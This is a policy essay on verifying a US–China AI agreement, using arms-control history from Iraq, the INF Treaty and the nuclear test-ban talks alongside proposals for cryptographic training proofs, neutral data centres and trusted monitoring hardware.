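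The verifier can offer at most 35 for compliance, since it could get 65 by fighting. Let τ be the chance that it detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A prover that cheats can then expect

−2 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × [15τ + 35(1 − τ)] = 41 − 16τ

Once τ reaches 37.5%, this is no better than the 35 it gets by complying. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum value of τ the transparency requirement. If a secret attempt had a 30% chance of success, the minimum would rise to 71%.

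There is also a maximum, called the security requirement. Suppose inspections detect 40% of attempts to cheat, which is enough to deter them, but also show inspectors where the prover's defences are weak. The verifier now expects 80 from a war and won't settle for less. The prover can expect 25 if it expels the inspectors and arms openly (−2 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 15). These demands add up to 105, but there is only 100 to divide, so no agreement is possible. If the inspectors had learned so little that the verifier expected only 66 from a war, an agreement would have been possible with the same detection rate.

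In the failed case, both states would gain from peace and the inspectors would catch enough cheating to deter it, but the agreement fails because the verifier cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors have learned. In general, an agreement that needs inspections is possible only if the prover can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. Daley argues that better monitoring can even shrink the range of possible agreements. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

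In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state whose rival cheated would be no worse off than it would have been without a deal. But this result depends on the assumption that weapons are only a cost. AI systems also earn money and do useful work, so limiting them may not produce any savings for the two sides to share. Protecting secrets could therefore remove one obstacle to an AI agreement without making either side want one.

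### Evidence from Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors. The United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate one without learning about the other. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

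Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff, the war would not have happened. This is probably too strong, since an American government that wanted Saddam gone might have invaded anyway. But the case shows how a state with no forbidden weapons can look guilty because it has something else to hide.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily count them. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor because countries could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use. Inspectors had managed to monitor such limits in defeated Germany, as even French officials acknowledged. But Britain refused to allow inspectors in, to hide a weakness rather than an advanced weapon. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material were dangerously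 low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The INF Treaty of 1987 is the most encouraging case. It covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of, so the United States at first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials then realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own sites, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. From 1986 they proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

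Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous. They decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, which inspections might expose without weakening the country. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because leaders who want an agreement have a reason to consider its risks small. The sensor may have mattered less than the wish for a deal. Coe and Vaynman note that their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures how important the arms races were, but it is little evidence of how often the tradeoff sustained them.

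### What a check on one training run might reveal

In the earlier example, country A declares a large training run and country B wants to check it. B also has to rule out a second, undeclared run at the same data centre. B could learn a great deal about A from a thorough check.

| What B would examine | Why B needs it | What else B could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | To calculate how large a run the site could carry out | A's computing power and its dependence on foreign suppliers |
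| Location of every chip | To confirm that A has not moved any | Targets for bombs or cyberattacks |
| Logs of use and repairs | To match working hours to declared runs | Bottlenecks, such as unreliable chips or a shortage of power |
| Training code and data | To confirm that the run was the declared one | Methods that A's companies spent years developing |
| Other work on the same chips | To rule out a hidden run | Military and intelligence projects |

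Harack and colleagues single out location as a problem because armed forces will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. Information about bottlenecks may be just as sensitive, for the same reason that Britain kept quiet about its stocks. If American officials learned from Chinese records that China's own chips often failed, they would know how well their export controls were working and what to restrict next.

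The model does not fully capture the problem of commercial methods, because B could use them without attacking anyone. Once B's engineers understood a better way to train AI models, A could not take that knowledge back, even if the agreement collapsed a month later.

Coe and Vaynman describe secrets as "colocated" with an activity limited by an agreement when an inspector checking that activity is likely to see them too. A ban on producing nuclear material would require visits to a few large plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easily disguised as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors at those bases would see much more that was unrelated to the ban.

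Many AI data centres could resemble the bases more than the plants. The same building might train a company's next model, process a bank's records and analyse images for the army. To rule out a hidden training run, B has to account for all of this work, including the parts the agreement allows. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that the tradeoff for AI is most severe when a state's own intelligence is insufficient and inspectors must enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on together.

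The tradeoff may also affect the two countries differently. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm an open society less, since its press already reports much of what inspectors would see. During the Cold War, this difference led the United States to favour inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them. The difference between the countries is less clear for AI, because American companies hide their training methods from the American press as well.

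### A proof that keeps the data private

The INF sensor answered one narrow question, and several researchers want similar checks for AI. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, calls this "structured transparency". The parties agree on a few claims that outsiders can check, and withhold the models, the training data and unrelated details of the site. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The idea has support in China too. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, writes that cryptography can already prove that something happened while giving away nothing about a model's weights or data. (Weights are the numbers that make up the model.)

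One kind of proof relies on repeating small parts of a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the basic method, in which the prover records snapshots of the model during training and the verifier replays some of the segments between them. With the digital fingerprints described earlier, A could let B check a run like this:

1. During training, A saves copies of the model and makes a fingerprint of each copy and of the data used.
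2. A gives B the fingerprints and keeps everything else.
3. B chooses some training steps at random.
4. A loads the saved model, data and code for those steps onto a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks them against the fingerprints, repeats the steps and compares the results with what A recorded.
5. B learns only whether everything matched.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system of this type so that scientists could check each other's claims about how they trained a model. They tested it on models with up to about two billion weights, far fewer than the largest models. At that size, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The system can also show whether a particular piece of data was used in training, which would help check compliance with a rule against training on, say, instructions for making pathogens.

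Liu and Sharma's practical version runs a sealed checking program on the trainer's own machines and assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. Two countries would need more protection than two research groups, because a foreign intelligence service would have far more resources to attack that program than a dishonest academic would.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a trusted computer that sees the data. It is a mathematical proof that a computation followed certain rules, and anyone can check it without learning the computation's inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning, with a proof that hides the training examples and reveals little more than fingerprints, agreed budgets and whether the developer kept to the policy.

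Such proofs are usually too slow for large training runs. Liu and Sharma cite a method that needs just under a second per training step for a model with ten million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, one step for a model with a trillion weights would take about a day, and training takes many thousands of steps. For now, replaying a sample of steps is more practical, but someone has to provide the computer to do it.

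### Where the data would be opened

Harack and colleagues would use the neutral facility mentioned earlier, probably a data centre in a third country. Nothing would normally enter or leave without both sides' consent. A would load its private records, B would load its tests, and only the results would come out. Each side might reserve the right to erase everything if the other tried to seize the building.

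A and B would still disagree about the tests. B would want to keep some of them secret so that A cannot prepare for them, while A would want to read them in case they are designed to extract its methods. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could run automated checks on the other's hidden code, but those checks would need to be trustworthy as well. An agreement would also have to limit what B may ask, because one yes-or-no answer reveals very little about a model, but B could learn a lot from the answers to thousands of well-chosen questions.

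MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that AI systems might eventually classify a data centre's work or test models without leaking sensitive data. One advantage of an AI inspector over a human is that both sides could watch its memory being erased. They would first have to agree on which AI to use, and the United States and China would probably each object to the other's models.

Security is the biggest problem for a neutral data centre. In 2025, Harack and colleagues knew of no robust public solution for protecting such a building from the most capable states, and they called the feasibility of one a major crux for AI verification. The American research organisation RAND is more optimistic. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technologies, such as links that carry data in only one direction, are enough to build data centres that protect AI models from state attackers.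 But these centres run models for an owner who can choose the builders and guards, whereas a neutral centre would have to satisfy two governments that each suspect the other of tampering with it.

### Managed access and separate sites

Another approach is to admit human inspectors but control what they see, which is known as managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hosts may cover sensitive equipment, put papers away and log off computers, as long as they make a reasonable effort to show compliance by other means.

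Managed access could work well for counting chips or tracing cables. It is less useful for checking a computation, because the code and data the host wants to hide are often what the inspector needs to see. For serious disputes that automated tests cannot settle, Harack and colleagues would let a human assessor examine the secret material and then live apart from most of society for a time. This condition is harsh, but an assessor who has learned about a new training method could otherwise pass it on.

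A third party could also inspect both sides and tell each only whether the other had complied. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) find that international bodies play a disproportionate role in inspections between adversaries, and infer that an institution's credibility matters. In Iraq, however, the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams even though the inspectors worked for the UN.

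The cheapest measure is to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start doing this now, since each can do it alone and it would make later inspections less of a risk to military secrets. Inspectors would have no reason to go near a submarine base, for example. Distance doesn't help, though, if the army rents computing time in a commercial data centre. To get the full benefit, governments would also have to run military and civilian work in separate data centres.

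Separation also raises the question of whether inspectors may visit the military sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, did not extend monitoring to the military bases suspected of explosives testing. They defend this as a sensible compromise. The exemption was tolerable partly because a base could not make a bomb without nuclear material, and inspectors were watching the plants that produced it. A military data centre with enough chips would have nearly everything it needed to train a forbidden model, so a similar exemption for AI could be much more dangerous.

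Harack and colleagues suggest putting data centres in shipping containers for armed forces that will not reveal where their chips are. Both sides would inspect a container and seal it with sensors inside. Its owner could then move it to a secret place while the sensors continued to report. The sensors might give away the location, for instance through distinctive sounds or vibrations, so the idea needs much more work.

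### Who vouches for the checking equipment

Most of these answers rely on devices that both sides trust. B worries that A has altered a device to hide violations, and A worries that B is using it to spy. Inspecting the device doesn't resolve these worries, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

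One proposed design doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. A gateway on the cables between A's data centre and the outside world would make fingerprints of all the traffic and send them to B. A simple optical splitter would give A a copy of everything B receives, so A could recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the gateway was sending nothing else. The gateway also needs random numbers, which either side might want to rig, so the two sides would generate them jointly through a digital version of a coin toss.

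Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Their design assumes that someone else monitors the building for hidden connections, secures the facility that later opens the data, and works out how to repeat AI computations exactly. The gateway is meant to make it very hard for A to get the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, but it would not directly stop the run.

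Another option is to publish the designs openly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to build checking processors from open-source components so that anyone can audit how they work. Auditing a design does not prove that a factory followed it, so rivals might still have to make the devices together. Harack and colleagues point out that American and Soviet engineers jointly developed nuclear verification methods during the Cold War. Shih and colleagues discuss how American and Chinese researchers might do mutually trusted research on AI verification.

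Harack and colleagues also propose paying outsiders who find flaws in the published designs. The rewards should attract independent researchers and companies, but an intelligence agency that found a way to read a rival's secrets through the checking equipment might gain far more by staying silent than by claiming a reward.

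## How much certainty is enough

Even if two rivals built checking equipment that both trusted, some doubt about compliance would remain. Verification is adequate when it provides the level of certainty that a government has decided to accept. Ola Dahlman chaired the group of scientists who prepared the monitoring of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In *Arms control verification* (2010), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Dahlman writes that one can usually describe what a verification system can technically do, but that its adequacy is "in the eye of the beholder". Dahlman notes that governments have disagreed about whether the same system was adequate for the same treaty.

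A seismometer's detection limit and false alarm rate can be measured, but they don't determine whether a one-in-ten chance of missing a small nuclear test is tolerable. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that depends on assumptions about the other parties' motives, the military usefulness of cheating and the scope for responding to it. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) try to measure how intensive the verification of arms control treaties is, with AI in mind. A good scale would let negotiators compare a draft AI agreement with older treaties, but they would still have to decide how intensive its verification should be.

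### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were difficult to verify because seismometers could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Experts meeting in Geneva that summer had designed a network of 170 control posts, which they expected to detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The experts left it unclear who would staff the posts and how to decide whether a visit was necessary.

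The number of inspections became the best-known dispute of the talks. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2003), a research group in Washington, show how far the American figure fell. In June 1959, officials discussed 100 inspections a year, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission thought even that was not quite enough. By the early 1960s the usual figure was 20, based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. It then fell to between eight and ten, and to seven in February 1963, according to Time's *World test ban chronology*. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides agreed on how inspections would work.

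The Soviet figure was usually three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, held that any more would amount to spying. His government withdrew the offer in late 1961 and again offered two or three at the end of 1962.

Suppose seismometers record 100 unidentified tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site if there is one secret test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there are five |
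|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Real inspectors would have done better, because intelligence would have pointed them to the most suspicious tremors. A fairly small chance of public exposure might also deter a government from cheating. But the arithmetic doesn't show that seven inspections would have been enough and three too few.

A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official account of the negotiations, describes two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets believed Dean had offered two to four inspections, and in December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept. Dean insisted he had mentioned eight to ten. In the department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary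 of State Rusk and the Editor*, the magazine editor Norman Cousins relays a Soviet official's claim that Khrushchev was convinced three inspections and three automatic seismic stations would fully meet American requirements. The Soviets may well have seen the American demand for seven inspections as a broken promise.

When the final round of talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections. The negotiators turned to a narrower treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions with its own instruments, and it left out underground tests. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

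It is hard to say how far verification caused this outcome. The two sides came within a few inspections of agreeing on a number, which suggests that a little more flexibility might have produced a complete ban. But neither military establishment wanted one. In April 1963, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States had to test "in all environments" to keep its lead. The Defense Department began preparing larger underground tests the month the treaty was signed, and underground testing soon became routine.

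### Real limits and convenient doubts

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) gives two reasons why disputes like this one recur. Rivals with no authority above them have to judge each other's behaviour while each is tempted to cheat or spy, and people who do not want an agreement make the resulting problems worse in order to block it. Governments agreed on verification arrangements when the important players at home and abroad wanted a deal and believed that workable checks would not cost too much.

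A doubt about verification can be correct even when it suits the people raising it. Edward Teller, who directed one of the American weapons laboratories, argued that a country could muffle an underground nuclear test. The effect was real, but as Daley points out, its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard muffling would be and the consequences for a government caught trying it.

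Doubts about verification can also be sincere but wrong. After a series of American underground tests in 1958, an Air Force office reported that small earthquakes in the Soviet Union were far more common than the Geneva experts had thought, so a ban would need more inspections. Soviet negotiators correctly rejected the new figures, but the Air Force work was so secret that a review didn't find the error until several years later.

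One way to judge an objection about verification is to ask whether the objector would accept the agreement if verification were solved. The Joint Chiefs would not have, because they wanted to continue nuclear tests regardless of what inspectors could detect. Ronald Reagan's administration eventually announced that a comprehensive test ban was not a priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily, which also suggests that verification had not been the deciding issue.

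*The politics of verification*, a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a similar example from the first talks on limiting strategic missiles. Richard Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator later wrote that Nixon must have known the demand had little or no chance. Soviet diplomats likewise proposed complete disarmament, which they could be sure the West would reject. But the study also finds that the two sides sincerely disagreed about verification. American negotiators thought promises were empty without controls, while their Soviet counterparts saw controls as espionage unless they came with disarmament.

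The same test is useful for AI. David Sacks objects that the United States can't verify what China does. But President Trump doesn't want to slow down while America leads, so a working inspection system might not change the policy.

### What American governments have accepted

In a later essay, *Verification and advanced co-operative security*, Gallagher (2002) observes that a government may demand strict verification because it wants high confidence or because it wants to stall the talks. It may ask for very little because it cares more about signing than about compliance, or because it has secrets to protect. The American standard has varied considerably over half a century.

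| Administration | Agreement | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower, 1959 | Ban on all nuclear tests | A "reasonable level of deterrence" |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Ban on all nuclear tests | Enough inspections to deter cheating |
| Nixon and Carter, 1970s | Limits on strategic missiles | "Adequate": detect violations large enough to matter, in time to respond |
| Reagan, 1988 | INF Treaty | "Effective": detect militarily significant violations in time to deny the violator any benefit |
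| George W. Bush, 2001 | Protocol on biological weapons | Reliably detect secret work with small amounts of pathogens |
| George W. Bush, 2002 | Strategic arms agreement with Russia | No detailed verification needed |

Eisenhower's phrase alarmed the chairman of his Atomic Energy Commission, who called it a new concept. Other officials answered that nobody had ever expected perfection. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, compared risks instead of looking for a safe level, and concluded that the United States would face more danger without a test ban than with one. In public the administration had to sound firmer. In *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, a record of U.S. Senate hearings on the talks, the administration's witness says that the country should never enter into "an illusory set of obligations".

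"Effective" verification, as Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze defined it for the Senate, is nearly the same standard as "adequate" verification, though the word sounds stricter. Both standards tolerate small violations. General John Shalikashvili, who reviewed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for Bill Clinton, went a little further, arguing that monitoring has value even against tests too small to detect reliably, because a violator cannot be sure of getting away with it.

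The George W. Bush administration applied almost opposite standards of verification to Russian missiles and biological weapons. It held that detailed checks on the missiles would only institutionalise mistrust, but it rejected the proposed checks on biological weapons as too weak. The cases did differ, since missiles are easier to count than germs and relations with Russia had improved, but each standard also led to the result the administration wanted.

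Some uncertainty about the smallest violations always remains. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes a 2020 State Department finding that Russia had carried out experiments with some nuclear yield, though the United States did not know how many. Each of these experiments would breach a standard that forbids any yield, but under Nitze's definition, officials would first have to show that the experiments gave Russia a military advantage it could use.

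### How quickly a violator could profit

Nitze's definition includes time, which matters more for AI than it did for missiles. Suppose a monitoring system has a 10% chance each month of detecting a secret training run, independent of the other months. The chance of detecting the run within n months is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Time until the violator profits | Chance of detection by then |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 34% |
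| 6 months | 47% |
| 12 months | 72% |
| 24 months | 92% |

A verification system that is adequate for one agreement could be inadequate for another. A new missile force takes years to build, so a system with a 10% chance of detecting it each month would probably do so before the force was ready. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months, and the same system would miss a secret training run of that length more often than not. To have a 90% chance of detecting a run within six months, the system would need about a 32% chance each month.

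More sensitive monitors would help, but they would also produce more false alarms. Suppose inspectors watch 200 sites, and each honest site has a 1% chance per month of setting off an alarm because of faulty equipment or unusual but legal work. That averages two false alarms a month, or 24 a year. If one site is hiding a run, with the 10% monthly chance of detection assumed above, only about one alarm in twenty is real. Sending inspectors every time would mean about 24 visits a year, and Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on seven. Waiting for a second alarm at the same site would avoid most of those visits, but it would also give a real violator more time.

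Engineers can say how many false alarms to expect at each setting, but not how many a government should tolerate, and governments may not agree on who should decide. In the test-ban talks, the Soviets insisted for years on a veto over inspections. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not taken effect, an inspection would need 30 of 51 votes on an executive council. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a surprise inspection of another, but according to Dahlman, none had done so by 2010, despite suspicions of cheating. For an AI agreement, the United States and China might find it easier to agree in advance on a response to common alarms, such as a request for records within 48 hours, and leave only serious cases to political leaders.

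### Daley's feedback loop

Mark Daley argues that the search for certainty can defeat itself. His example is a US–China agreement to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. It would give each side warning of what the other was doing without limiting either. He assumes that both want such warning, then describes how they could still fail to agree:

1. Each state fears that inspectors will spy, so it limits their access.
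2. Limited access leaves the other side in doubt about compliance.
3. People whose consent the agreement needs, such as legislators and security officials, use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

AI could speed up this loop. Routine reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a state has to consider what its rival could infer from those reports with the better AI systems available a few years later.

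There is good evidence that fear of spying limits the access states give inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found this in several arms races, and Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A narrow enough check can reduce the fear, as with the sensor at the missile factory under the INF Treaty.

Limited access leads to doubt only when a state can't find out what it needs by other means. The 1963 treaty has no inspections, and its text doesn't mention verification, because the superpowers could tell from their own monitoring systems whether anyone had broken it. States have no comparable way yet to monitor computations in data centres, so Daley's argument is stronger for AI than it was for atmospheric tests.

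The claim that doubt raises the standard is less well supported. The mistaken earthquake figures led the United States to ask for more verification in 1959. But over the next four years, its demand fell from as many as 100 inspections to seven, even though the Soviets offered no more access. Better data probably explain part of the fall. Kennedy also badly wanted a test ban, because he hoped it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly to China. Leaders who want an agreement can accept more doubt, but they have to persuade others to accept it too. Kennedy's officials knew that hostile testimony from the Joint Chiefs could defeat a treaty in the Senate, where approval takes a two-thirds majority.

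Negotiators can also meet a higher standard of certainty without more access by narrowing what the agreement covers. The 1963 test ban did this by leaving out underground tests, so those tests continued for decades. The United States and China could similarly leave out military data centres, as the certification scheme for civilian AI would.

Daley proposes three ways to slow the loop. The first, which he calls "filterability", is that monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. This would directly address the fear of spying, but Daley admits that nobody knows whether it can work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six limited verification tasks, all far simpler than a national system. Filters also can't control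 what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

Another proposal is for experts to test suspected ways of cheating under conditions agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding, independent replication and stated margins of error. A trusted panel would handle the sensitive cases and publish only its conclusions. Such a review might have caught the earthquake error years earlier. It would do less to persuade someone who opposed the agreement for other reasons, because, as SIPRI notes, states and individuals tend to use evidence to reinforce what they already believe.

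The proposal with the best record is joint testing before negotiations begin. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, American and Soviet scientists tested their methods together by each measuring an explosion at the other country's test site. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude in *The politics of verification* that the negotiations of 1982 to 1990 on two older testing treaties changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, even though people misused technical arguments during them. Two decades would be far too slow for AI, so Daley wants short cycles of tests that experts revise as the technology changes. These could start unofficially.

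### Planning for the worst case

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) gives similar advice, drawing on nuclear verification. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst who also co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* essay criticising the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, wrote it with James McKeon. They argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both at home and abroad, and expect the same for AI. They urge specialists to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, work out definitions in detail, and set up an exchange between verification experts.

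Their first lesson is that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The more harm a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to ignore the worst case. Fear of a Soviet first strike influenced American planning throughout the Cold War. The equivalent fears in AI are that a superintelligence escapes control or that a rival crosses a decisive threshold first. A government that plans only for such cases will want near-certain detection, which no monitoring system can provide.

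Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* adds that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not and went ahead with the test. But no one has a comparable calculation for advanced AI, and a government can't dismiss a danger merely because its probability is unknown.

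The opposite view is that arms control's usual standards are too lax for AI. Gallagher explains that Cold War governments could tolerate small violations because each side had so many weapons that a little cheating would hardly change the balance. She thought newer dangers, such as careless work with pathogens, left much less room for error. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* argues that if China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, secretly producing material for 30 more would not entirely upset the balance, but that for countries with no nuclear weapons, uncertainty about material for even one or two would matter a great deal.

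AI could resemble the second case if one secret run produced a lasting lead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, accepts the need for a deal but demands equally strong proof of compliance. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview from October 2026, Harris predicts that a deadly AI accident will drive Trump and Xi to negotiate. Washington would then have to confirm that China had stopped, and Harris says the technology to do that with confidence does not exist.

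High stakes do not by themselves justify a stricter standard, because the lack of an agreement can be catastrophic too. Invented numbers can illustrate McNamara's comparison of risks. Suppose a country would suffer 60 units of harm if it lost an open race, and 100 if a cheating rival overtook it while it held back. If it has a 40% chance of losing the open race, racing would cause it 24 units of harm on average. It should then accept an agreement as long as the chance of undetected cheating is below 24%. That limit would be the same if both harms were a thousand times larger.

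The limit does change with the kind of disaster a government expects. If the open race also carried a 10% chance of a loss of control with a harm of 100, and an agreement removed that danger, the expected harm from racing would be 34 and the country could tolerate a 34% chance of being cheated. If the harm from being overtaken by a cheat were 300 instead of 100, the limit would fall from 24% to 8%. A government that mainly fears losing control of AI therefore has reason to accept weaker verification, while one that mainly fears a rival's secret breakthrough has reason to insist on much stronger verification. Panda and McKeon describe both fears as typical of AI.

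## What happens after a violation is detected

In January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* published "After Detection—What?", an article by the American strategist Fred Iklé. Diplomats were then arguing about how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after an inspection found a violation. He argued that a government will cheat even if it is nearly sure that inspectors will catch it, as long as it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

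Iklé's 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined the possible reactions to a violation. He expected little from world opinion, because he thought the public would soon forget, and he thought economic and political sanctions would influence cautious governments more than adventurous ones. The injured country could also rebuild the forces it would have had without the agreement. But Iklé argued that the violator would then be no worse off than if it had never signed, and would be better off if nobody reacted.

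To deter cheating, the injured country has to threaten something worse than a return to the competition that existed before the agreement. It must be willing to pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous rivalry, which is a lot to ask of the country that kept its word. Its leaders may also have other plans with the violator that seem more promising than punishing a past violation.

Roberts adds that in treaties with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear cheating, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. Disputing the evidence is also more convenient than joining in sanctions.

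### A radar in Siberia and an army in Germany

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only along the edges of their territory, facing outward, so that the radars could not help guide a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Its receiver building was 270 feet high, too large for anyone to have expected to hide it from satellites.

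*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) cites former Soviet officials who say their government knew the site would break the treaty. A legal site further north was on permafrost, where building would have been difficult and expensive. They doubted that Washington would treat the breach as more than a technicality.

Ronald Reagan's administration demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar completely and never dropped the demand, but it threatened very little. The measures Reagan announced in 1986 mostly continued existing weapons programmes, and none responded specifically to the radar. In March 1987 he told Congress that compliance with past agreements was an essential condition for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty. This is largely what Iklé had predicted. It is hard to say that Reagan was wrong, since the INF Treaty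 was worth having.

Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions, and Russia later asked to turn what was left of it into a furniture factory. Koch and colleagues attribute his decision to American persistence and his wish for better relations with the West. The six-year wait did little harm because the radar never went into operation.

Enforcing German disarmament after the First World War went much worse. France wanted strict enforcement, but Britain feared that pressure would bring down Germany's new democratic government and distrusted French ambitions. The threat of military occupation did produce some compliance in the 1920s, but the Allies seldom used it. By 1927 both countries were tired of the subject. Hitler rearmed openly in 1935, so detection was no longer an issue, and Britain responded by negotiating a naval agreement with him.

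Koch and colleagues also studied Iraq and North Korea. Of their four cases, only the radar case ended with the violation corrected peacefully. They concede that they chose cases in which someone had cheated, so their sample would exclude any cases in which fear of the response kept a government from cheating.

### Adding the response to the formula

The earlier deterrence formula assumed that whenever country B caught country A in time, it responded. Let r be the chance that B actually does so. If A keeps its gain g whenever it escapes punishment, and loses L when B catches and punishes it, cheating changes A's position on average by

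(1 − pr)g − prL

A does better by complying when

pr > g/(g + L).

In the example of a lasting military lead, g was 9 and L was 1, so pr must exceed 90%. If B responds only half the time, r is 0.5, and even inspectors who catch every violation can raise pr only to 50%, which is too low for the agreement to work.

An r of 0.5 is not an especially pessimistic assumption. If a response needs three governments, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to it, all three will agree only about 51% of the time.

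B could make up for a low probability of responding, r, with heavier penalties. With perfect detection and r at 0.5, the penalty L would have to rise from 1 to more than 9. With 90% detection, it would have to exceed 11. Inspections can also reduce the gain from cheating, g. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 report, treats this effect separately from the chance of detection. A state that has to hide its training run may have to make it smaller or slower. If that cut g from 9 to 3, the required pr would fall to 75%, which is still impossible to reach if B responds only half the time.

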